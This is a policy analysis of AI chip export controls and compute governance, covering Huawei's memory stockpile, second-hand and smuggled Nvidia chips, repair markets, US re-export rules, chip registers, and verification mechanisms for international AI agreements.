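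Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei wouldn't reach a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch estimates that Huawei will make only about 750,000 with HBM, so they were right about the shortage. But they gave too little weight to the slower memory, which they considered unsuitable for leading models.

Limits on parts and servicing could reduce the output of chipmaking machines that China has already bought. A supplier would then keep some control over machines it has sold, which is impossible with a finished chip. Patel and colleagues welcome American plans to restrict subsystems, the major components inside these machines. But they warn that companies in countries without similar controls, such as Switzerland's VAT Group, could continue to supply China.

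Toolmakers would bear most of the costs of a ban on servicing. Several get well over 40% of their revenue from China, and customers there would have a strong reason to replace them. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion to copy foreign machines and build factories. A ban that shuts down a factory for ordinary chips also hurts companies that have nothing to do with AI. A supplier can avoid some of this harm by restricting service only at factories that make advanced chips, but it has to know what each factory makes and whether engineers move parts between them.

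### Whether stockpiles buy time only once

Defenders of export controls can answer that a stockpile only delays the controls' effect. Huawei can't buy another seven million stacks of memory, and Epoch AI expects that once the stockpile runs out, Chinese production will depend on the memory that domestic factories can make and smugglers can bring in.

The delay so far has been modest. Epoch's figures imply that the stored memory will have gone into 300,000 910Bs and about 890,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, which together equal around 800,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total stock of compute at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a figure that two analysts reached independently. If that total includes all those chips, China would have had two million without the stored memory, so the memory made its stock 1.4 times as large. With world compute growing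 2.3-fold a year, that gain amounts to a delay of about five months. ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within an order of magnitude, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

Even a few months' delay can matter if the buyer uses the time to build a lasting source of supply. Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies kept production going until SMIC could take over, but the memory stockpile may run out before CXMT can do so. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. AI Frontiers expected Chinese manufacturers to supply about 600,000 chips, but Downing's report that none had HBM in volume by late November makes the lower estimate look more plausible. SemiAnalysis projects that CXMT's HBM production capacity will increase twentyfold between the end of 2025 and 2028. If it does, the shortage after the stockpile runs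 out will be severe but temporary.

The supplier can also give the buyer another chance to stockpile. After restricting the A100 and H100, the United States allowed sales of the A800 and H800, and after restricting those it allowed the H20. Chinese companies placed large early orders each time they expected the next ban. Patel and colleagues object to selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a similar reason, arguing that the chips would keep Chinese companies supplied until domestic production caught up.

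## Second-hand sale, repair and the movement of old chips

A buyer who can no longer get new chips can still look for used ones. An H100 that an American cloud company replaces usually still works, and the company may not know who will own it two sales later. How well a cut-off works therefore depends partly on what other owners do with the chips they replace.

### Where chips go after their first use

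Data centre owners often keep their old chips to run finished models and buy newer ones for training. Analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro, quoted in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), say that running models often doesn't require the latest hardware because an operator can use more chips instead of better ones. They add that newer software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it originally was.

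When an owner sells, the buyer may be a smaller cloud company, a start-up or a dealer who tests and refurbishes the chips. In July 2026 the trading platform Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used Nvidia chips, mainly A100s and H100s. Buyers have asked for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). These figures are for requests, not completed sales, and there is no reliable count of how many used AI chips change hands each year.

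A broken chip still has some value. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware-review outlet, found independent repair shops that salvage components from dead boards. Unwanted hardware goes to recyclers or landfills, and nobody publishes figures on how much.

### What used chips cost

Prices are slightly better documented than volumes. Most are asking prices, and the companies that collect them often trade in chips or advise buyers. Laurent (2026) warns in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* that prices depend on a chip's condition and seller, so they don't establish a general discount for used chips. The H100 prices below come from Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. The Chinese prices come from Telepolis.pl's Polish-language report of Financial Times findings, *Chiny poległy. Tamtejsze firmy nadal wolą zachodni sprzęt*.

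| Chip | When and where | Dollars per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H100, new | mid-2024 to early 2026 | 25,000–40,000 |
| H100, used | mid-2024 | up to 50,000 |
| A100, new | 2026 | 10,000–12,000 |
| A100, refurbished | 2026 | about 7,800 |
| A100, used, from private sellers | 2026 | 2,000–4,000 |
| A100, as part of a server | China, late 2025 | about 3,500 |
| A100, as part of a server | China, June 2026 | up to about 10,500 |

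The private sellers' price comes from a single Reddit comment. The Financial Times gave a price of up to 600,000 yuan for a whole server, three times the price at the end of 2025, so the Chinese figures assume eight chips per server. If that is right, some Chinese buyers were paying about as much for a six-year-old design as the first customers paid in 2020.

Used H100s briefly cost more than new ones in 2024, presumably because buyers could get them immediately. Their price fell sharply when supply recovered. A used chip's price therefore depends at least as much on the wait for new chips as on its age.

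### The Princeton argument and the shortage of 2026

Nvidia had defended long accounting lives for chips by pointing to the many buyers of older ones. In a Princeton CITP article responding to Nvidia, Kshirsagar argues that this defence works only if there are enough such buyers, they can absorb old chips as fast as new ones arrive, and rents for old chips are healthy. He doubts all three conditions. Nvidia's data-centre business was earning more than $115 billion a year, and he puts the market for older chips at a fraction of that. A used H100 also needs power, cooling and skilled staff, so the companies best placed to buy old chips are largely those that want to sell them.

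He compares Nvidia to Tesla. When Tesla cut the prices of its new cars, used ones lost 25% to 30% of their value a year, because few people would buy a used car for the price of a new one. He thinks each new generation of Nvidia chips lowers the prices of used chips in the same way.

He concludes that customers were paying little more than running costs, citing December 2025 rents of $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100. The figures don't support this. If an A100 costs about 35 cents an hour to run, as in the earlier worked example, its rent was nearly four times its running cost. An A100 also earned nearly two-thirds of an H100's rent with less than a third of its speed. If new generations had sharply reduced the value of old ones, the A100's rent should have been much lower.

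Rents then went up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. Tesla's price cuts hurt the owners of used cars because anyone could buy a new car instead. By contrast, many companies that wanted a Blackwell chip in 2026 couldn't get one soon, so they had no reason to turn down an H100.

Kshirsagar's mechanism could still work in a glut, but he was wrong about the timing. Whether the glut comes while a country is under embargo matters a great deal for controls.

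### How many chips reach China illegally

CNAS (2023), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, guessed that hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips would reach China in 2023. The center's estimate for 2024 was about 140,000, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. This was based partly on 132 listings that CNAS (2025) found on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among sellers who gave a figure, those selling servers said they had about 1,200 chips on average, and those selling cards about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, and dealers can easily advertise chips they don't have.

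Epoch AI reached its estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, allowed for false allegations, and scaled the total up for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The weakest part is the detection rate. Epoch's central assumption, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

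Trade statistics offer some independent support. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records often differ for innocent reasons, but seldom by this much. At the average price in the largest court case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

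Smuggled chips are mostly recent models, and smugglers kept up with Nvidia's new releases. Epoch estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were from the H100's generation, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from the newer Blackwell generation. The average smuggled chip had about 0.9 times the computing power of an H100 in 2024 and 1.7 times in 2025.

### What has reached the courts

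Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. In one, American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. Epoch estimates that this amounted to roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. One of the three, a contractor, later pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A co-founder of the company pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say the third defendant is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

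The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found servers and racks with only about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the roughly 50,000 missing chips may not all be in China. The Justice Department is investigating, and in late November 2026 the US government put the company on a trade blacklist, according to Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs*.

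Most other cases are much smaller. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports the arrest of a Californian computer dealer accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. One of his orders was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 a chip if each server held eight. In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300s, Nvidia's top Blackwell chips, entered China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five American prosecutions of 14 defendants. Several defendants have pleaded guilty, and one ruling excluded key evidence.

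Prosecution is slow relative to how long chips stay useful, and while a conviction may deter other smugglers, it doesn't recover the servers already smuggled. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, so the first servers could have run for more than two years before anyone was publicly charged.

### Whether fast or slow obsolescence helps the embargoed buyer

If chips become obsolete quickly, their first owners replace them early and many cheap used chips reach the market, including some that will end up with buyers the export controls are meant to stop. If chips become obsolete slowly, first owners keep them and fewer cheap ones are sold, but any that reach those buyers stay useful for longer. Kshirsagar's critics and supporters have argued about this in terms of company profits. It is not obvious which outcome is worse for export controls.

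One way to compare them is to ask how much computing power first owners could release. Suppose they replace chips after $T$ years, a share $s$ of the chips survives each year, and purchases grow by a factor $G$ a year. The computing power they release, as a share of what they buy in the same year, is

$$\left(\frac{s}{G}\right)^T$$

With 5% of chips failing each year, this gives:

| First owners keep chips for | Purchases grow 2.3× a year | 1.5× | Level |
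|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7% | 25% | 86% |
| 6 years | 0.5% | 6% | 74% |

At recent growth rates, the used chips that reach the market each year add little to the supply of new ones, because their owners bought them when the industry was far smaller. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, or 3% to 4% of the AI computing power added worldwide that year. To match that with chips retired after three years, Chinese buyers would have needed half of all such chips. If owners kept their chips for six years, all the retired chips in the world wouldn't have been enough.

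So for a country of China's size, leaks of new chips matter more than any trade in old ones. Cheap used chips are a more serious concern for Scher and colleagues' limit than for the balance between the United States and China. The 51 or so A100s that the limit would allow at an unmonitored site would cost around $100,000 at $2,000 each, $400,000 at the refurbished price, and more than $500,000 at the highest Chinese price. A large supply of cheap A100s would therefore make it much easier for a small group to assemble a cluster of that size.

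Evidence from 2025 and 2026 favours the second outcome, in which few chips escape but those that do keep their value. The price of an A100 server in China tripled, which would have been unlikely if American companies had been selling off their old A100s in large numbers. Chip rents in China used to be lower than American ones because smuggled chips were plentiful, but by June 2026 they were as high or higher.

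Prices in China rose quickly because new chips were scarce, Washington was closing smuggling routes, and Chinese customs had reportedly stopped even some chips that had export approval. A server with eight B300s had sold there for about $589,000, but by June 2026 it cost $1.1 million, against roughly $400,000 in the United States, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. In November sellers in Shenzhen quoted a Washington Post reporter $3 million to $3.4 million, when the American price was $500,000 to $600,000. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, which summarises the Post's findings, takes the open sale as a sign that the controls leak. The controls do leak, but prices five or six times the American level also suggest that supply falls far short of demand. One seller said his customers included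 Russians and Iranians, so some chips that reach China may go on to other countries.

Because AI chips become obsolete slowly, a supplier's failure to control them can matter for years. A chip that got past supply controls in 2023 was still valuable to its Chinese owner three years later.

A crash in AI investment would make things worse in both respects. Indebted cloud companies would have to sell chips, perhaps to anyone who offered cash. Growth would also slow, so the released chips would make up a much larger share of supply (up to 86% in the table) and would fall behind new chips more slowly. The controls have not yet been tested under forced sales and slow growth together.

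### The repair trade

Nvidia says it offers no support or repairs for smuggled chips, so their owners have to use other repairers. By July 2025, about a dozen small Chinese companies offered to fix banned Nvidia chips, mainly H100s and A100s (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, Reuters, carried by BNN Bloomberg, 2025). One company, with 15 years of experience repairing gaming cards, could repair up to 500 AI chips a month and tested them in a room with 256 servers. Another could repair about 200 a month and charged roughly 10% of the original price (*Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*, The Decoder).

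At full capacity, these two companies would repair 8,400 chips a year, nearly 3% of the roughly 300,000 chips that Epoch estimates smugglers had brought into China by mid-2025. This percentage isn't a failure rate, because customers also bring in A100s they bought legally before the controls, and the same chip can be repaired more than once. But it does suggest that repair keeps a fair number of chips in use.

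If 5% of a holder's chips fail each year and repair shops fix half of them, the annual survival rate rises from 95% to 97.5%. After ten years, the holder has 78% of its chips instead of 60%. Some faults should be easy to fix, such as the corroded resistors that disabled GPUs on the Titan supercomputer.

Repairing an A100 for a tenth of its original price costs about $1,000 to $1,500. An American owner who could buy a working one for $2,000 to $4,000 might not bother, but a Chinese owner who would have to pay $10,500 for a replacement certainly would. Export controls therefore make repair more worthwhile, which raises the survival rate of the chips they were meant to make scarce. The higher survival rate barely affects a holder's share of the world's computing power, but it helps a holder that wants to keep a particular capability for a long time.

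### How American law treats resale and re-export

American export law applies to a controlled chip each time it is resold. It covers re-export, which means shipping the chip from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfer, which means passing it to a new user within the same foreign country. The rules depend on a chip's performance, not its age, so an A100 still needs a licence to go to China six years after its launch. The rules also forbid anyone to trade in or service a chip they know was exported illegally. However, selling such a chip inside China breaks no Chinese law, and American prosecutors can rarely reach a dealer in Shenzhen.

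Until November 2026, the restrictions mainly covered shipments to China and sales to companies whose headquarters or parent company was there, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Chinese companies could still rent computing power in other countries. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on 19 November and changed several of these points.

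Anyone who sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within one of those countries, now needs a licence. This includes a Malaysian company selling a used H100 to another Malaysian company. Sales to buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the seller reports them every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule introduces a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with a different exemption.

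The rule also covers how data centres use their chips. Anyone who sends chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the rule's measure of speed. This is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 2,400 A100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that chips already running can fall under the rule if their use changes, even when their present owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

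A sale inside the United States is not an export, which leaves a gap in export controls that is difficult to close. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that some American firms with Chinese owners had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. One of these firms agreed to lease 300 B300 servers to a Taiwanese company known mainly for importing whisky. The US government hasn't accused that firm of wrongdoing, and much of this trade may be legal. But Nvidia records the original sale as American, so its accounts are of little use for finding out where the chips are a year later.

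### Nuclear material has no second-hand market

Plutonium has no open second-hand market. Governments own or license nearly all of it, and selling it privately is a crime almost everywhere, though people occasionally try. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report voluntarily, lists 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was out of official control, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 14% involved nuclear material of any kind, including natural uranium. Most of the rest involved items such as lost medical sources and contaminated scrap metal.

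States reported 236 incidents involving nuclear and radioactive material in 2025, up from 147 the year before, but Environment Africa Mag (2026) attributes the increase to late reports of earlier events. Smuggling of weapon-usable material is far rarer. Of the 3,686 incidents up to 2019, 290 involved trafficking or malicious intent, 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*.

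The amounts were also small. The largest seizures included about 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague in December 1994 and 363 grams of plutonium at Munich airport in August 1994. Each was roughly a tenth of what a bomb might need. States report only what they find and choose to disclose, so a larger sale could have gone unnoticed.

Smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The same share of the world's highly enriched uranium would be 37 tonnes, enough for more than a thousand simple bombs. Chip controls can still work when this share is smuggled because they usually aim to keep a rival behind, and 3% isn't enough for the rival to catch up. Nuclear controls have to stop almost everything, since a few dozen kilograms are enough to make a country a nuclear power and the material will still be usable in fifty years.

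### Registers, buy-back and destruction

The monthly reports under the new American rule are a step towards the chip registry that Asterisk's article proposed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they must name the buyer, the seller, their parent companies, the product and the quantity, but serial numbers are not on the list. An official could see from these reports that 500 H100s went to a company in Thailand, but could not tell whether the 500 H100s there a year later were the same ones. Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use.

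The Megaspeed case shows how a register can reveal that chips are missing. A comparison of the number of chips that went in with the number still there showed a difference of 50,000. A register can't show where the missing chips went, and a smuggler won't update it. But it makes it easy for honest owners to account for their chips, so an owner who can't do so becomes a suspect.

The database itself would be cheap, as several countries register more cars than there are AI chips in the world. Inspections would cost much more, and they would have to be thorough. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that auditors accepted a count of 2,107 servers after the real ones had left for China. Owners would object that the register exposes how much computing power they have, which competitors want to know. Other governments may not want the US government to keep a list of equipment on their territory.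 And if every resale needs paperwork, small dealers may stop selling chips, and some useful chips will go to waste.

In a buy-back, a government or manufacturer would buy old chips before anyone else could. At the refurbished price of about $7,800 each, 100,000 A100s would cost $780 million and provide about 32,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $25,000 per H100-equivalent, as much as the cheapest new H100. At $2,000 a chip, the same purchase would cost $200 million. A buy-back is cheapest after used prices have collapsed, which is also when large numbers of cheap chips would otherwise start to reach other buyers. It would make little sense in a shortage like that of 2026.

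The United States took a similar approach when it bought the uranium from 500 tonnes of Russian weapon material, and it recovered its money by selling reactor fuel. A chip buyer could likewise rent the old A100s to universities under supervision. But lawful owners are the most likely to accept a buyback offer, and an owner willing to break the law can get a far better price in China. A guaranteed price for old chips would also make new ones a safer investment, which would encourage companies to buy more of them. Manufacturers could lease chips instead of selling them and buying them back, but they would then have to finance the chips themselves.

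Certified destruction would permanently take a chip out of use, and it would be familiar to the many companies that already shred old hard disks to protect their data. The main cost of destroying a working chip is the lost sale. A company that destroyed 10,000 A100s would give up between $20 million and $78 million at the 2026 prices, and a hospital or university could have used those chips. Destroying them would be hard to justify while so many lawful users can't get enough computing power.

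Dead chips are worth little to their owners, but repair shops use them for parts. A rule requiring owners to shred them, including the board and memory, would cost very little. However, it would slow the repair trade only where it applied, and the dead boards already in China would remain available for parts.

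## Undeclared chips, and how replacement brings new chips under new rules

A register that covers only future sales leaves out every chip already sold. An agreement to limit computing power therefore needs a declaration of existing chips, as a nuclear agreement needs one of existing material, and some way to judge whether that declaration is complete. If a state declares only 90% of its chips, inspectors can monitor all of those and still miss a banned training run on the other 10%.

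Nuclear inspectors have to work with incomplete production records that go back to the 1940s. Chip records should be better because chips from the last two years provide most of the world's AI computing power, and the companies that made and sold them should still have the invoices. Inspectors could compare total factory output with what states declare. They would then have to explain the difference, which would include broken, resold and smuggled chips as well as any a government had hidden.

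### How much of the stock has a known owner

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate the size of that difference. They report that Epoch counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch treats as a single group, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

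These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures capacity in this unit, so one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies a total of about 20 million, which matches the 20.2 million "chips". Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) supports the same total, since it describes an error of 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the whole.

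Inspectors have to find physical chips, so it matters whether missing chips are counted individually or in H100-equivalents. A million missing H100-equivalents could be 440,000 B200s or more than 3 million A100s. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates have been smuggled correspond to about 466,000 chips.

"Traced" also overstates what was done, because nobody followed individual chips from the factory to a data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the estimates divide Nvidia's total sales among the largest buyers, using Nvidia's remarks about its customers, analysts' estimates and what each buyer spends on equipment. For example, Epoch raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11% to 13% for 2025 because Meta's spending had grown so quickly. This is a sensible way to estimate how much Meta owns, but it doesn't give an inspector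 serial numbers or addresses. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has identified the data centres that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

The 3.36 million H100-equivalents are what is left after Epoch AI subtracts the owners it can estimate, not a hidden stock. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the likely owners, including CoreWeave and dozens of smaller cloud companies, firms that buy their own chips, and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. Most smuggled chips are presumably in this category too, because Nvidia first sold them to somebody outside China. Any error in the subtraction also changes the remainder. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which had inflated the category by around a million H100-equivalents. If Koopmanschap and Barten took their figures before the correction,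 nearly a third of the 3.36 million should not have been in the category.

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could find the owners of much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That remaining million is a guess, and it is no larger than the Oracle error. An inspectorate that could read company accounts should do much better than outside researchers.

Even honest owners would have trouble giving an exact figure. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its maker delivers it to a direct customer, often a company that assembles servers. The chip may then take weeks or months to reach a data centre and start running. At 2.3-fold growth a year, the chips sold in the past month make up nearly 7% of the world's computing power, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. On the day of the declaration, more computing power could be in transit or awaiting installation than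 Koopmanschap and Barten think is missing. Small omissions would therefore be common, and deliberate ones would be hard to pick out.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide inspectors' work into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, keeping new chips from going to unmonitored places, and finding existing undeclared chips. They conclude that finding undeclared chips is the first task to become impractical as the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks. A very large data centre is conspicuous, but a small one looks much like other buildings and fewer people know about it. Because better software reduces the number of chips needed, the search gets harder each year. The other two tasks stay practical longer because inspectors already know which chips to watch or which factories make the new ones. These conclusions rest on public research, and intelligence agencies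 may be able to find more undeclared chips than it suggests.

The paper also gives one reason for optimism. If inspectors control all new supply, they need to find hidden chips only when a state joins, because none can be added later. In the stock equation, $F = 0$ for the hidden stock from the day the state joins, so the stock can only shrink.

### How long an undeclared stock matters

Suppose one state hides 2% of the world's AI computing power, the same share as the gap in the US plutonium accounts. At the end of 2025, that would be about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose also that the state loses 5% of them a year and gets no more.

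| Years after the declaration | Hidden H100-equivalents still running | Share if the world total grows 2.3× a year | Share if the world total stays level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 343,000 | 0.14% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 310,000 | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 239,000 | 0.0003% | 1.2% |

If the race continues, the hidden stock's share of total computing power falls by a factor of about 14 in three years, so a state that hid chips to keep up with its rivals would gain very little. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, five times the hidden stock. An agreement that lets its members keep adding chips under inspection can therefore tolerate a rather poor baseline.

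If the concern is a fixed dangerous capability, the second column of the table matters more. After three years, 343,000 of the 400,000 undeclared H100-equivalents are still running, and with software improving 3× a year, they can do what more than 9 million could have done at the start. The undeclared chips therefore become more dangerous over time, until the state reaches that capability. The state probably needs far fewer than 400,000. A stock of 2,000 H100-equivalents, which may be plenty for a small model, is 0.01% of the world's total, much too small to show up as a gap between factory output and declarations.

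Hidden chips are most valuable during an agreed halt, because a hidden project can keep advancing after the leaders stop. Suppose the largest developer had 10% of the world's computing power when it stopped, five times as much as the hidden stock. By the delay formula, the hidden project would match that developer's last model in about a year and a half if software improved 3× a year, and could then overtake it. If the agreement also slowed software improvement to 1.1× a year, catching up would take about 37 years. Inspectors would therefore have to find nearly every hidden chip at the start of a halt unless the agreement also restricted research, which would give them much more time.

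A hidden plutonium stock matters in all three cases. The plutonium in the US gap would be enough for 600 warheads, many times what a first bomb needs. That would be true however many warheads a rival built, and a ban on new production wouldn't reduce the stock. A mistake in the baseline for nuclear material is therefore permanent under any agreement, whereas a government can make a mistake in the baseline for chips less serious by choosing an agreement that lets the inspected stock keep growing.

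### How quickly a rule on new chips reaches the fleet

Governments can also avoid part of the baseline problem by regulating only new chips. The simplest rule is a chip register. A more ambitious rule requires chips to support a rough location check, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal must travel there and back at no more than about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A licensing rule would go further by making chips stop working unless the authorities renewed their permission.

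Such a rule covers almost nothing on the first day, then spreads as owners replace old chips and add new ones. Suppose yearly shipments grow by a factor $r$ and every chip stays in service for $L$ years. Shipments $x$ years ago were $r^{-x}$ times today's. The chips in service come from the last $L$ years of shipments, and after $a$ years the chips under the rule come from the last $a$. Dividing one total by the other gives the share of the fleet that the rule covers:

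$$\frac{1-r^{-a}}{1-r^{-L}}$$

This holds until $a$ reaches $L$, when the last uncovered chip retires. If shipments don't grow at all, the share is simply $a/L$. For chips that last six years, the formula gives these results:

| Years since the rule began | No growth | Shipments grow 1.5× a year | 2.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 33% | 61% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 77% | 92% |
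| 4 | 67% | 88% | 97% |

The rule's coverage rises mainly because of fast growth, which is also the main reason an embargoed holder's share shrinks. At 2.3-fold growth, chip lifetime hardly affects coverage, and the rule would still cover 81% after two years if chips lasted ten years. With no growth, a ten-year life would reduce the two-year figure from 33% to 20%.

The formula works for computing power or for numbers of chips, but the results can be very different. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the total computing power of the chips Nvidia sold tripled, while the number of chips stayed level. If both trends continued, a rule on new chips would cover 89% of Nvidia's computing power after two years but only a third of its chips. Inspecting the other two-thirds would be a much larger job than their 11% share of computing power suggests.

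Registration needs no change to the chip, but secure meters and licences do, so rules requiring them can't cover any chips until manufacturers can build them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. The estimate for adoption agrees well with the table. The development time is the bigger worry, because the world keeps buying chips without the mechanisms in the meantime. At 2.3-fold annual growth, the stock of those chips would be 3.5 times as large after 18 months and 28 times as large after four years.

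*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that data-centre chips log occasional snapshots of the models they train, so that inspectors can check later for forbidden training runs. It argued for starting early, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features. By the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s. If every chip made from 2023 onward had carried the logging feature, chips with it would have provided well over 90% of the world's computing power within three years. However, the feature might not have been ready in time, and no government was close to requiring it.

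### Why the uncovered chips may be the ones that matter

A coverage figure of 92% would be a good measure of protection only if violators chose chips at random. Someone planning a secret training run will look for chips that neither report their location nor need a licence. Most other buyers have no reason to avoid the new chips, which are faster. Once the rule is in force, old chips might even sell for more than their speed justifies, because some buyers can use no others.

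The old stock also shrinks much less than one would expect from the percentages. If 20 million H100-equivalents were uncovered when the rule began and owners lost 5% of them a year, about 17 million would still be running after three years. If 2,000 are enough for a violation, a violator would need about one in 8,500 of those.

Inspections can't make up for gaps in the records. In Shavit's proposal, inspectors would keep a directory of every chip's owner and examine a random sample of the listed chips. If 1% of those chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a chip missing from the directory can't be sampled, however large the sample is. Shavit therefore wants an investigation whenever an owner reports that many chips were lost or destroyed.

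Shavit accepts that governments may be unable to upgrade or even locate older chips. Together with ordinary processors, these chips limit how small a training run the system can reliably detect. Shavit expects older chips to matter less over time because of Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips. That is right when developers are racing against rivals with newer chips, but older chips can still be used to reach a fixed level of capability. Shavit argues more persuasively that the newest capabilities, which society most needs time to adapt to, will probably still need large quantities of chips that inspectors can monitor.

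### Retrofitting old chips and moving them under inspection

Existing chips could also come under new rules before they are replaced. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe a secure second processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what it does. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with, and its sealed case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

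Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would put much of the verification equipment in the data centre. They find that states can already verify some agreements with existing hardware, such as a promise to pool chips for a shared project. They judge that rules about what a data centre computes can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, during which states would build and install special verification hardware and set up a data centre that all sides trust.

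Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread a large training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres too, and retrofitting would be more expensive because somebody would have to install and protect the hardware at many more sites. Developers could also use undeclared chips together without keeping them all in one place.

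Retrofitting old chips adds less when shipments grow quickly. If shipments grow 2.3-fold a year, a rule on new chips covers 82% of computing power within two years, which is how long engineers might need to develop a retrofit, and the old chips that remain may not justify the expense. If production halts, a rule on new chips covers nothing, so inspectors must fit equipment to old chips, guard them or destroy them.

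The draft treaty notes on the If Anyone Builds It website favour guarding existing chips at first. States would bring every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors could watch the chips or confirm that they were switched off. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. A company with a smaller cluster might have to move its chips into a larger building and use them over the network, as cloud customers already do. The notes call this the only feasible option short of destroying existing chips, because today's chips aren't secure enough for remote monitoring. They suggest retrofitting the chips might take one to two years, but only if somebody is already tracking them.

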